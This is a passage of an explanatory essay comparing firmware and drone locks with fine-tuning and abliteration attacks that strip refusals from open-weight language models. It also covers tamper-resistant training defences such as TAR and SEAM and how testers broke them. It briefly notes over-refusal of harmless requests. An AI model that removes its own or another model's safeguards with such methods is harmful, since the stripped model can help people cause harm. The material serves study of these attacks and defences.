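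Locking everything was also cheaper. In many home routers, one package of firmware runs everything from the radio to the parental controls. To protect only the radio settings, a maker has to keep them where the rest of the firmware can't overwrite them, which may take a different hardware design and help from the chip supplier. To lock the whole router, it needs only a signature check. Few customers ever install other firmware, so the maker loses few sales by shutting them out, whereas it can't sell a router at all without FCC approval. (Training an AI model to resist modification has a similar cost if it also blocks lawful fine-tuning.)

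Linksys, another router maker, managed the narrower lock by keeping the radio settings of its WRT routers separate from the main firmware, which owners could still replace. Many people bought that line because it accepted other firmware, so Linksys had a commercial reason to do the extra work.

### The objections and the clarification

In 2015 the FCC proposed extending the security duty to more kinds of radio devices. Thousands of people commented, more than 1,000 of them through a website run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The Software Freedom Law Center's *SFLC Files Comment with FCC Arguing Against Overbroad Rules* (2015) argued that the FCC has no authority over software that neither affects a transmitter nor causes interference.

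Researchers objected because they needed to change router firmware to do their work. Dave Täht, who worked on reducing delays in home networks, helped put together a filing with more than 260 other people. They asked the FCC to make manufacturers publish their source code, fix known security flaws within set times and leave updates under the owner's control. Their best argument was that makers often stop issuing security patches while people are still using a router, and a volunteer project may then be the only source of fixes. A lock that protects the public from interference can also keep those fixes out, leaving the router open to attackers who can use it against other people.

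In November 2015 Julius Knapp, who ran the FCC's engineering office, wrote that the agency did not mean to encourage manufacturers to block all changes to their devices' software. The FCC also revised its guidance. It dropped the question about DD-WRT, a third-party router firmware, and asked what controls kept the radio within its approved limits when a device allowed third-party software.

The clarification barely changed makers' incentives, because a total lock still satisfied the FCC. One maker answered the reworded question in a later application by stating that its products accepted no third-party firmware and that it did not work with outside developers. EFF complained that the clarification had come after the damage was done.

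### What TP-Link agreed to

TP-Link, a large router maker, settled with the FCC in August 2016 and paid $200,000. Some of its routers had a menu that let users choose another country, which allowed the routers to exceed their approved power on certain channels. CommLawBlog places the violation in the 5 GHz band, but Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) and EFF both place it at 2.4 GHz, where the radar problem doesn't arise. TP-Link had provided the menu itself, so owners didn't need third-party firmware such as DD-WRT to break the limit. The FCC held TP-Link responsible for a setting that users could reach, much as the EPA judged a carburettor by any mixture that its exposed screw allowed.

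TP-Link could have fixed this by removing the menu option. Instead it blocked all software changes, including third-party firmware that had nothing to do with power. The FCC thought this went too far and used the settlement to push the company to find a way to allow third-party firmware. Seventeen months before, the agency had asked makers how they kept DD-WRT off their devices.

Sources disagree about how much TP-Link promised. EFF called the settlement a win that would require the company to let customers install third-party firmware. The Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation* describes an agreement to work with open-source developers and chip makers towards that goal. Täht, commenting as mtaht (2016), rejected EFF's reading in *The FCC order does NOT say that TP-Link will allow third-party firmware!* Täht seems to be right, because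 the text Techdirt quotes commits the company only to "investigate" solutions. The FCC may not have been able to demand more. CommLawBlog points out that no FCC rule required routers to accept third-party software, and its writers could not recall another settlement in which the agency had imposed a term based only on a policy.

There seems to be no count of modified routers before and after the 2014 rule, so nobody can say how much it reduced modification. Owners who wanted other firmware could easily turn to routers that allowed it. They could buy from Linksys or from Asus, which also said it would keep supporting people who modify their routers, or keep using older devices that the FCC had exempted.

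### The dormant European rule

The European Union wrote a broader version of the American duty into Article 3(3)(i) of its 2014 Radio Equipment Directive. The American rule prohibits transmission outside the approved limits and in principle leaves other changes alone. The European provision would require radio equipment to block all software until someone has demonstrated that the equipment and the software comply together. A volunteer project whose firmware runs on hundreds of router models might have to demonstrate this for each one.

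The EU's legislators foresaw the risk and wrote in the directive's preamble that makers should not abuse the compliance check to shut out software from independent developers. But a preamble only helps courts interpret a law and imposes no duty of its own, so a maker in TP-Link's position would face little legal risk in ignoring it.

The provision currently binds nobody, because it applies only to types of equipment that the European Commission names in a further regulation. The Commission can add and remove such duties. It activated three neighbouring points of the article, on network security, privacy and fraud, and then adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) to repeal the measure that had activated them.

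In April 2025 the European Commission asked for evidence on activating point (i) as well. Europalov's *Radiodirektivets krav til anvendelse på rekonfigurerbare radiosystemer* reproduces the aim, which is to keep reconfigurable radio equipment compliant throughout its life, particularly after software updates. The Commission's *Activation of EU rules on radio equipment for reconfigurable radio systems* (2025) gave the second quarter of 2026 as the planned date for a regulation. The Commission has apparently not adopted one, though that date has passed.

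### Copyright as a second lock

Copyright law also restricts American owners who want to bypass a software lock. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998 mainly to protect films and music, forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and the software in a car or tractor is such a work. A farmer who broke the lock on a control unit to repair a tractor therefore risked breaking the law even if no other rule prohibited the repair. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice.

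In October 2015 the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for cars, trucks and farm machinery. It allowed owners to break a software lock when this was necessary for diagnosis, repair or "lawful modification". Carmakers and the tractor maker Deere had opposed the exemption. Deere argued that its customers had only an implied licence to use the software in their machines.

The EPA also objected, telling the Copyright Office in July 2015 that the locks helped prevent tampering with emission controls and that an exemption would make the Clean Air Act harder to enforce. In response, the Librarian of Congress delayed the exemption for a year so that agencies could prepare. The Librarian also excluded any act that broke another law, including EPA rules, so removing or disabling a diesel engine's emission controls remained illegal.

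The EPA had reason to worry, since repairing emissions controls and deleting them require the same access. But copyright law had not stopped the trade in deletes. The EPA's later estimate of pickups with deleted controls starts in 2009, six years before the exemption. Two months after its letter, the agency accused Volkswagen of hiding a defeat device in its software, and supporters of the exemption argued that locks also protect manufacturers who cheat. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers who first exposed Volkswagen's emissions measured exhaust on the road and did not need to read the code.

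The exemption has since grown. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the requirement that the owner do the work, and in 2021 added exemptions for repairing consumer devices and for installing other software on routers. The 2024 round renewed the vehicle exemption and added access to the data that vehicles record. These exemptions expire in October 2027 unless the Librarian renews them. The Librarian can permit people to break a lock but can't lift the statute's separate ban on selling tools for breaking it. A farmer who can't write such a tool may therefore have no legal way to buy one.

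Much of the repair dispute has therefore moved from breaking locks to getting access from the maker. In 2023 Colorado became the first state to require makers of farm equipment to give owners and independent mechanics the tools and software for repairs. The law does not let them use those tools to take a machine permanently out of compliance with emission rules. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and two states sued Deere, alleging that it supplied its full repair software only to its dealers. The EPA has also largely reversed its 2015 position, as its February 2026 guidance to makers of farm machinery showed.

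Regulators still disagree about whether giving owners access is safe. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that gives owners and independent garages access to the data that cars transmit. In June 2023 the federal road-safety agency told carmakers not to comply, because hackers might use the same access to control a moving car. Two months later the agency accepted access over a short-range wireless link, which a mechanic beside the car can use but a distant attacker can't. This was better than a general lock because it prevented remote attacks and still allowed repairs. A federal judge rejected the carmakers' challenge to the law in February 2025.

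### DJI gives up a lock

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began building flight restrictions into them in 2013, though no law required it. Its geofencing system compared a drone's position with a map of restricted zones. According to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone would not take off inside a zone, and it slowed down and hovered if it reached the edge of one. If it got inside anyway, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it only sideways as it descended.

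After a DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, the company announced an update that would block flights within 15.5 miles of central Washington (Kedmey, 2015). DJI called the update mandatory, but most owners could decline it. Some owners also used modified control apps to remove the geofencing. DJI responded by detecting unofficial apps and disabling them unless the user installed the official version, according to the company statement in DroneXL's *DJI's response to the security weakness reported in the NY Times*.

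On January 13, 2025, DJI began replacing the no-fly zones in its American apps with warnings that pilots can ignore. It had started making the same change in Europe a year earlier (DJI, 2025). The company argued that aviation law makes the operator responsible for a flight, and that in more than ten years regulators had never required geofencing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed to Hunterbrook that it did not require geofencing.

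The lock also obstructed lawful flights. A pilot with instant FAA approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request. DJI acknowledged that its map of airport zones did not always match the FAA's. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said that about half of America's urban area lies in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection could need both approvals. The company was particularly concerned about rescue teams, though DroneXL (2025) notes that DJI had no documented case of a delay causing a death. DJI also employed staff around the clock to unlock drones, but it denied that saving money on them was a main reason for removing the lock.

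Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, criticised the decision. In Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, he said there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and he worried most about pilots who don't know the airspace rules. Welsh said the system "was never going to stop a bad actor". Both can be right, because geofencing, like the narrow filler necks on American cars, probably prevented mistakes without stopping anyone who was determined. DJI replied that it had seen no evidence of greater risk in Europe, but gave no figures.

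Many reports mentioned that a small DJI drone collided with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles on January 9, 2025, and damaged it. The collision happened four days before the change, while the geofencing was still in place, so it is poor evidence against the change. The airspace restriction there was temporary, and Hunterbrook explains that a drone could enforce a new restriction only if it had downloaded it from the internet before the flight.

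Some critics suspected a political motive, since Congress was considering a ban on new DJI models. DJI denied this, and if it hoped to win over American regulators, it failed. In August 2026 the FCC proposed banning DJI drones with thermal cameras, laser scanners or aerosol systems, including models it had already approved (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*).

DJI mainly argued that authorities no longer needed the lock because they had Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. American rules have required it since March 2024, but C-UAS Hub points out that drones under 0.55 pounds are exempt. Owners can also tamper with it. *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DJI warned about a pirated copy of its app that lets drones take off in restricted zones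 and also switches off Remote ID, the safeguard that was supposed to make the lock unnecessary.

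## Fine-tuning attacks on released model weights

Pilots who use the pirated DJI app don't have to break the lock themselves, because someone else already has. AI models with their safeguards removed spread the same way, but removing the safeguards is also much easier than breaking DJI's lock. In 2023 researchers removed them from a large open-weight model for less than $200, and by 2026 a newspaper could do it in under ten minutes.

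### Why refusal is easy to remove

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the tokens already written affect which one comes next. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They took versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma from before and after safety training, and compared the probabilities that each version gave to every token in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly at the start of an answer but much less further in.

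These opening words strongly affect the rest of the response. The safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its responses to harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made the version without safety training start with similar words, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. When they made the safety-trained models start with the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate rose from almost zero to more than half.

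This shortcut arises partly from the examples used in safety training. People who write refusals for training refuse in the first sentence, because it would be unnatural to start giving instructions for a bomb and then decline. Later, when the model is trained with rewards on its own answers, it soon opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, so there is rarely a harmful opening to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to the way these models generate text, in which each new token tends to be consistent with the ones before it. An answer that starts as a refusal will usually stay one, so training does little to change the later parts of the answer.

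A fine-tuning attack has to change little in a model to remove its safeguards. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on 100 harmful examples, six adjustments to its weights raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%. The model didn't have to learn anything new, because it still had its knowledge from pretraining.

### Harmful training, harmless training and abliteration

The most direct fine-tuning attack trains the model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this makes the model comply with harmful requests well beyond those in the examples. Training on 100 or fewer examples removed most of the effect of safety training that had used thousands or even millions. Ten examples with no harmful content, which taught the model to put obedience first, had much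 the same effect. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models and screen the training data for harmful content.

Users can also lose safeguards by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models comply with more harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than that of an attack. The new training may overwrite some of the earlier training, or shift the model's balance between helpfulness and caution. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor school pupils could make it less safe without noticing. Vehicle laws differ on whether tampering must be intentional, so an accidental change like this would count as tampering under some of them but not others.

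Abliteration removes a model's refusals without further training. As a model processes text, its intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the average activations for harmful requests with those for harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activations, and removing that direction stopped the model from refusing.

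If a model's internal state consisted of two numbers, and the second controlled refusal, removing the refusal direction would turn (3, 4) into (3, 0) and leave the first number, and whatever it represents, unchanged. In a real model the direction involves thousands of numbers, but the principle is the same. Editing the weights makes the change permanent.

Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 models they examined, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Strengthening the direction had the opposite effect. A Gemma model that normally listed the benefits of yoga refused to do so, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

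After abliteration, three Qwen models from Alibaba complied with 78% to 84% of harmful requests, but three Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23%. The Llama models came with default instructions to be safe, which anyone running the model can delete. Without those instructions, they complied with 61% to 80%.

Refusal also involves more than one direction in a model's activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, found a different direction for each, and showed that parts of the refusal behaviour survive when one direction is removed. *Minionese* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated refusing from recognising harm. A manipulative prompt suppressed the model's refusal, but its activations still marked the request as harmful. Removing refusals may therefore leave the model able to tell harmful requests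 from harmless ones, and only break the link between that ability and its answers.

### The falling cost of an attack

Qi, Zeng and colleagues aimed one of their attacks at GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI never released. They fine-tuned the model on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. Hosted models are therefore also vulnerable if customers can fine-tune them, but the host can still tighten its screening or close the service.

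The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) attacked released weights in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. With one graphics processor and a budget of under $200, they cut the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 model to about 1%. In *Badllama 3*, the next paper in the same BadLlama series, Volkov (2024) did the same to a Llama 3 model of equal size in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Volkov estimated that the processor time needed for such an attack had fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

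The attack produces a file of under 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model. A single user could easily pay for the whole attack, whereas an engine tuner needs thousands of customers to recover the cost of breaking a lock.

These early studies gave stronger evidence that models complied than that their answers were useful. Volkov's main measure counted any attempt to answer as a success, even if the answer was nonsense. The modified models did about as well as the originals on general exams, and Volkov thought their harmful answers looked reasonable, but nobody had yet systematically checked the quality of those answers.

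In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained models to be especially susceptible to particular jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, and then used those prompts on them. Their measure also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and the most effective version of the attack consistently came close to the highest possible score. Training an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on average, and as few as ten harmful examples could remove refusal almost completely. In several cases newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones.

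Murphy and colleagues concluded that releasing any model that users can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable and will help with anything. That is a fair description of a model that anyone can download, but it is a little strong for the hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on which they ran most of their tests, because those companies can still reject a customer's training data.

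### Nine attacks on 21 models

Researchers had tested safeguards with different attacks and measures, which made their results hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against modification. They tried 40 variations of each attack on each model. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's result on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

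That limit matters because a careless attack can badly damage a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues ignored the limit and maximised only compliance, one Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The model then complied with almost any request but probably couldn't give much useful help.

Every model failed against at least one attack, with a worst score above 0.74 even for models with extra defences. Jailbreak-tuning did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 or 0.82, so an attacker loses very little by using the simpler method. Harmless fine-tuning also made the models more likely to give harmful answers, as it had in 2023.

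Most of these models had no more than 8 billion parameters. In a few trials with larger ones, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for a small one, so size alone did not seem to help. The evidence is thinner for the best open-weight models, which now have trillions of parameters. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that someone has removed refusals from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But it warns that abliteration is uncertain at that scale and often makes the model perform worse.

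Hossain and colleagues did not include abliteration among their nine attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) applied it to an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On three sets of harmful requests, compliance rose from 5–13% to 85–97%. These results overstate how often a single modified model would comply, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version complied.

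By 2026 people could remove a model's safeguards without understanding how the methods worked. In May the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without special hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2026). The stripped model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The newspaper also worked with Alice, an AI safety group, to test a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3, which wrote code for stealing credit card details and stories describing child sexual abuse. This was a demonstration rather than a measurement, and the newspaper did not report whether the technical answers were correct. Google replied that abliteration was a known problem for all open models.

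### Counting the modified models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The first number is hard to reconcile with 10a Labs' census, which found about the same number of original stripped models on Hugging Face by March 2026 but counted those made by any method. Weidmann may have included repackaged copies. Either way, there are thousands of stripped models, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds are versions of a single OpenAI model, gpt-oss.

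Download counts are a poor measure of use. One person may download a dozen versions and run none of them, and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly, while a single download can power a website with thousands of users. Someone who removes a model's safeguards at home, which now takes minutes, and never shares the result won't appear in any count. People with the most to hide are among the most likely to do this, so public counts are probably least reliable for the most dangerous uses.

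The counts also don't show whether the models contributed to harm. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a list, kept by the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism, of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an assistant. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. The list covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many of the plotters used a stripped model.

The connection is clearest for models that generate images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Unlike chatbots stripped of their refusals, variants made for sexual deepfakes usually need a new ability, because a model has to learn a particular person's face to produce convincing pictures of them. A census that looks only for missing refusals could overlook many of these variants.

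### Why people want models that don't refuse

Many users have lawful reasons to remove refusals. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, as when a crime novelist asks about poison or a network administrator asks about malware. The problem is common enough that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that measures both how well models answer harmless requests and how reliably they refuse harmful ones. Security researchers also need models that will imitate an attacker.

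Unmodified models also help with many requests they are supposed to refuse. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a trial in which Tech Against Terrorism sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, but across the whole trial about a third of responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Stripping a model therefore changes its answers less than it would if unmodified models always refused, though it still saves the user from inventing a cover story and lets them work without a company watching.

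### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

Kuo and colleagues point out that attackers' fine-tuning often removes refusals without adding any new ability. Adding one takes relevant data, more computing power and someone who can tell whether the training is working.

OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers had been measuring how often a released model refused requests when they should have measured what it could do after someone modified it. The team assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

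OpenAI easily removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. After this training, the model refused almost none of them, and its general abilities changed little.

OpenAI then trained the model to solve biology problems and search the web. Its scores rose considerably, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could look things up. It still scored lower than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on three of the company's four biology tests, and one point higher on the fourth. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The modified model did better than human experts on one written test but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

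The extra training made almost no difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Neither version could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising ideas, and practice at hacking didn't fix these problems.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models already available, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison was reasonably cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't try to improve competitors' models as it had its own, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous. But OpenAI used limited training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have achieved more. It also didn't try further pretraining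 on the biology texts it had filtered out.

The standard itself has a more serious weakness. If every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the last, successive releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like the cause. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also considering absolute risk. Özcan and colleagues add that OpenAI judged itself by its own framework, with no outside oversight.

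Even so, this was a better test than counting refusals because, like the EPA's rule on carburettors, it was based on what the product could do after tampering. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

Few developers seem to have published such a test since, though the idea has gained support in principle, including from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), the company that made GLM-5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI. It appeared in November, after GLM-5.3 became public.

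Governments have also tested open-weight models, but not always in the form an attacker would use. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, when British and American government institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, they used the version Moonshot hosted, with its safeguards in place. Those safeguards didn't stop the model from trying to develop ways to exploit software flaws. As with gpt-oss, removing refusals would have made little difference to that part of the test, and the main limit was the model's ability.

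### How far open models trail closed ones

If ability is the main limit, the danger of a stripped model depends on how capable the best open-weight models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

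The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. In the British and American test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5.

Epoch AI made its estimate before Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may not have narrowed the gap in cybersecurity as much as in other areas. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This safeguard limits the model's abilities, so an attacker would have to add the missing ability, not just remove a refusal. It may not be fully effective, because a model that is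 very good at writing software may be able to work out much of what it wasn't taught.

These gaps are much longer than the delay that refusal training provides. Volkov noted that in 2024 someone took 20 days to publish a good version of the largest Llama 3 model with its refusals stripped out. In 2026 Weidmann said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The public therefore has a few months after a capability appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one, but perhaps only hours or days more before a version without refusals appears.

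Very large models are also harder to tamper with. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the risk comes mainly from attackers with substantial resources. *Guardrails Under Test* warns, however, that anyone with enough servers could strip the safeguards from such a model and rent out access to it from a country with permissive laws, so customers would need only an account.

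## Training models to resist modification

A developer can't block an attack on a model it has already released, so any defence against fine-tuning has to be in the weights. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed a goal for such defences. The model should work normally on ordinary tasks, but adapting it to a harmful one should take so many examples or so much computing time that an attacker would rather start from scratch.

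Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model's safeguards in place when someone later changes its weights. Some methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until the attacks fail. Others arrange the weights so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the whole model. Outside testers have broken the leading examples with few resources. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data has resisted tampering much better, but mainly for scientific knowledge and in fairly small models.

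### Simulating the attack

Henderson and colleagues tested their method on a small language model of an older type. The method largely prevented retraining the model to identify people's gender, without harming its ability to identify their professions. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed the approach for modern chatbots in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and called their method TAR, for tampering attack resistance.

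TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge about weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters so that dangerous texts produced random-looking activations inside it. Fine-tuning easily undoes a safeguard like this, so they then repeated the following cycle 750 times:

1. Take the current weights and run a simulated attack on them, consisting of 64 steps of fine-tuning on dangerous material. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.)
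2. Measure how much of the restricted ability the attacked version has recovered.
3. Calculate a change to the weights that would leave the attacked version less capable, and apply it to the original, unattacked weights.
4. In the same update, adjust the weights to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

In mathematical terms, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

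Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and 𝔼 is the average over different attacks. The outer loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked model is still safe. The retain term, L_retain, is low when the unattacked model predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The two λ values weight these terms. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted L_TR four times as heavily as L_retain.

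Tracing exactly how a change to the original weights would carry through 64 steps of training would take too much computation. TAR instead calculates the correction for the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights, as if the attack had only shifted them by a fixed amount.

Tamirisa and colleagues got better results with an outer loss that rewarded entropy than with one that rewarded the defender whenever the attacker's error was high. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability. With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed through all 64 steps. When the loss rewarded high error, the error shot up during the attacker's first few steps and then fell again, so the attack still succeeded.

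The researchers tested the TAR model on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which serve as a proxy for knowledge of weapons without revealing any. On the biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended model scored 70% and the TAR model 28%. Across 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35%, while models with earlier defences returned to above 60%. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts worked 64% of the time on the TAR model and 73% on the ordinary model.

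Tamirisa and colleagues did not try to stop attackers who could afford a large fraction of the original training cost, which is reasonable because such attackers could train their own model. More worryingly, TAR gave uneven protection against fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, the method researchers used in 2023 to remove Llama 2's safeguards for under $200.

### Small changes that broke the defences

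In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the attacks on the published TAR model, using the original code and changing only the random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the other raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each raised the score above 60%. A real attacker can also run an attack several times and keep the best result.

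RepNoise, an earlier defence that turns the model's activations on harmful requests into noise, had the same weakness. Its developers' code always presented the attack's training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three training speeds they tried. Both defences also failed more consistently when the attack used a popular training program instead of the developers' own.

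Qi and colleagues then worked out why TAR had seemed to resist some attacks. The first few steps of fine-tuning changed the weights enormously, which probably damaged the model too badly for the attack to recover. An attack that began more gently avoided this problem and regained most of the lost knowledge every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their outer loss because the alternative protected the model only during an attack's first steps. Even so, much of TAR's protection in longer attacks seems to have come from those steps.

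The knowledge had also remained in the model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless biology texts, its score on the restricted questions largely recovered, although the texts could not have taught it the answers. RepNoise failed after training on 100 harmless examples. An early version of the TAR model had scored about 25% in the original test, which looked only at which letter it ranked highest. Without any further training, it scored over 45% when it received the questions in its normal chat format and graders read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology questions.

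Tamirisa and colleagues reported their results in a way that made TAR look stronger than it was. They first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 "adversaries", but in the biology tests 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. They also emphasised the average result, although an attacker needs only one setting that works. Later versions of their paper claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

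### Making the attack ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that makes a model fail when someone tries to train it for harmful uses, much like a moped intake that breaks when someone tampers with it. Henderson and colleagues used the term "self-destructing" first, but their method only slowed harmful training, while SEAM makes that training damage the model.

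Each training step moves a model's weights in the direction that reduces errors on a batch of examples fastest. An attacker can normally train a model to give better harmful answers without losing much of its other ability. SEAM changes the weights so that the directions for harmful and harmless examples are opposed. It does this by lowering the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If a model had two weights and harmless examples called for a change of (2, 1), harmful examples would ideally call for (−2, −1). Each step of an attack would then undo some of the model's general ability.

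The full training objective has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta L_{\text{trap}}$$

The trap term is the cosine similarity. The unlearning term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker must change the model more to restore them, and damages it more in the process. The refusal term trains the model to decline harmful requests, which also keeps it stable. When Wang and colleagues left this term out, the model did little better than guessing even before anyone attacked it.

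In their standard test, Wang and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters with 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps, using adjustments of five sizes. Weak attacks left the model mostly harmless, and strong ones wrecked it. In a harder version, SEAM's training covered seven categories of harm and the attacks used the others. The strongest of these attacks reduced the model's average score on general tests from 51% to 27% and its harmfulness score to zero. An undefended model under the same attack scored 78% for harmfulness and lost little ability.

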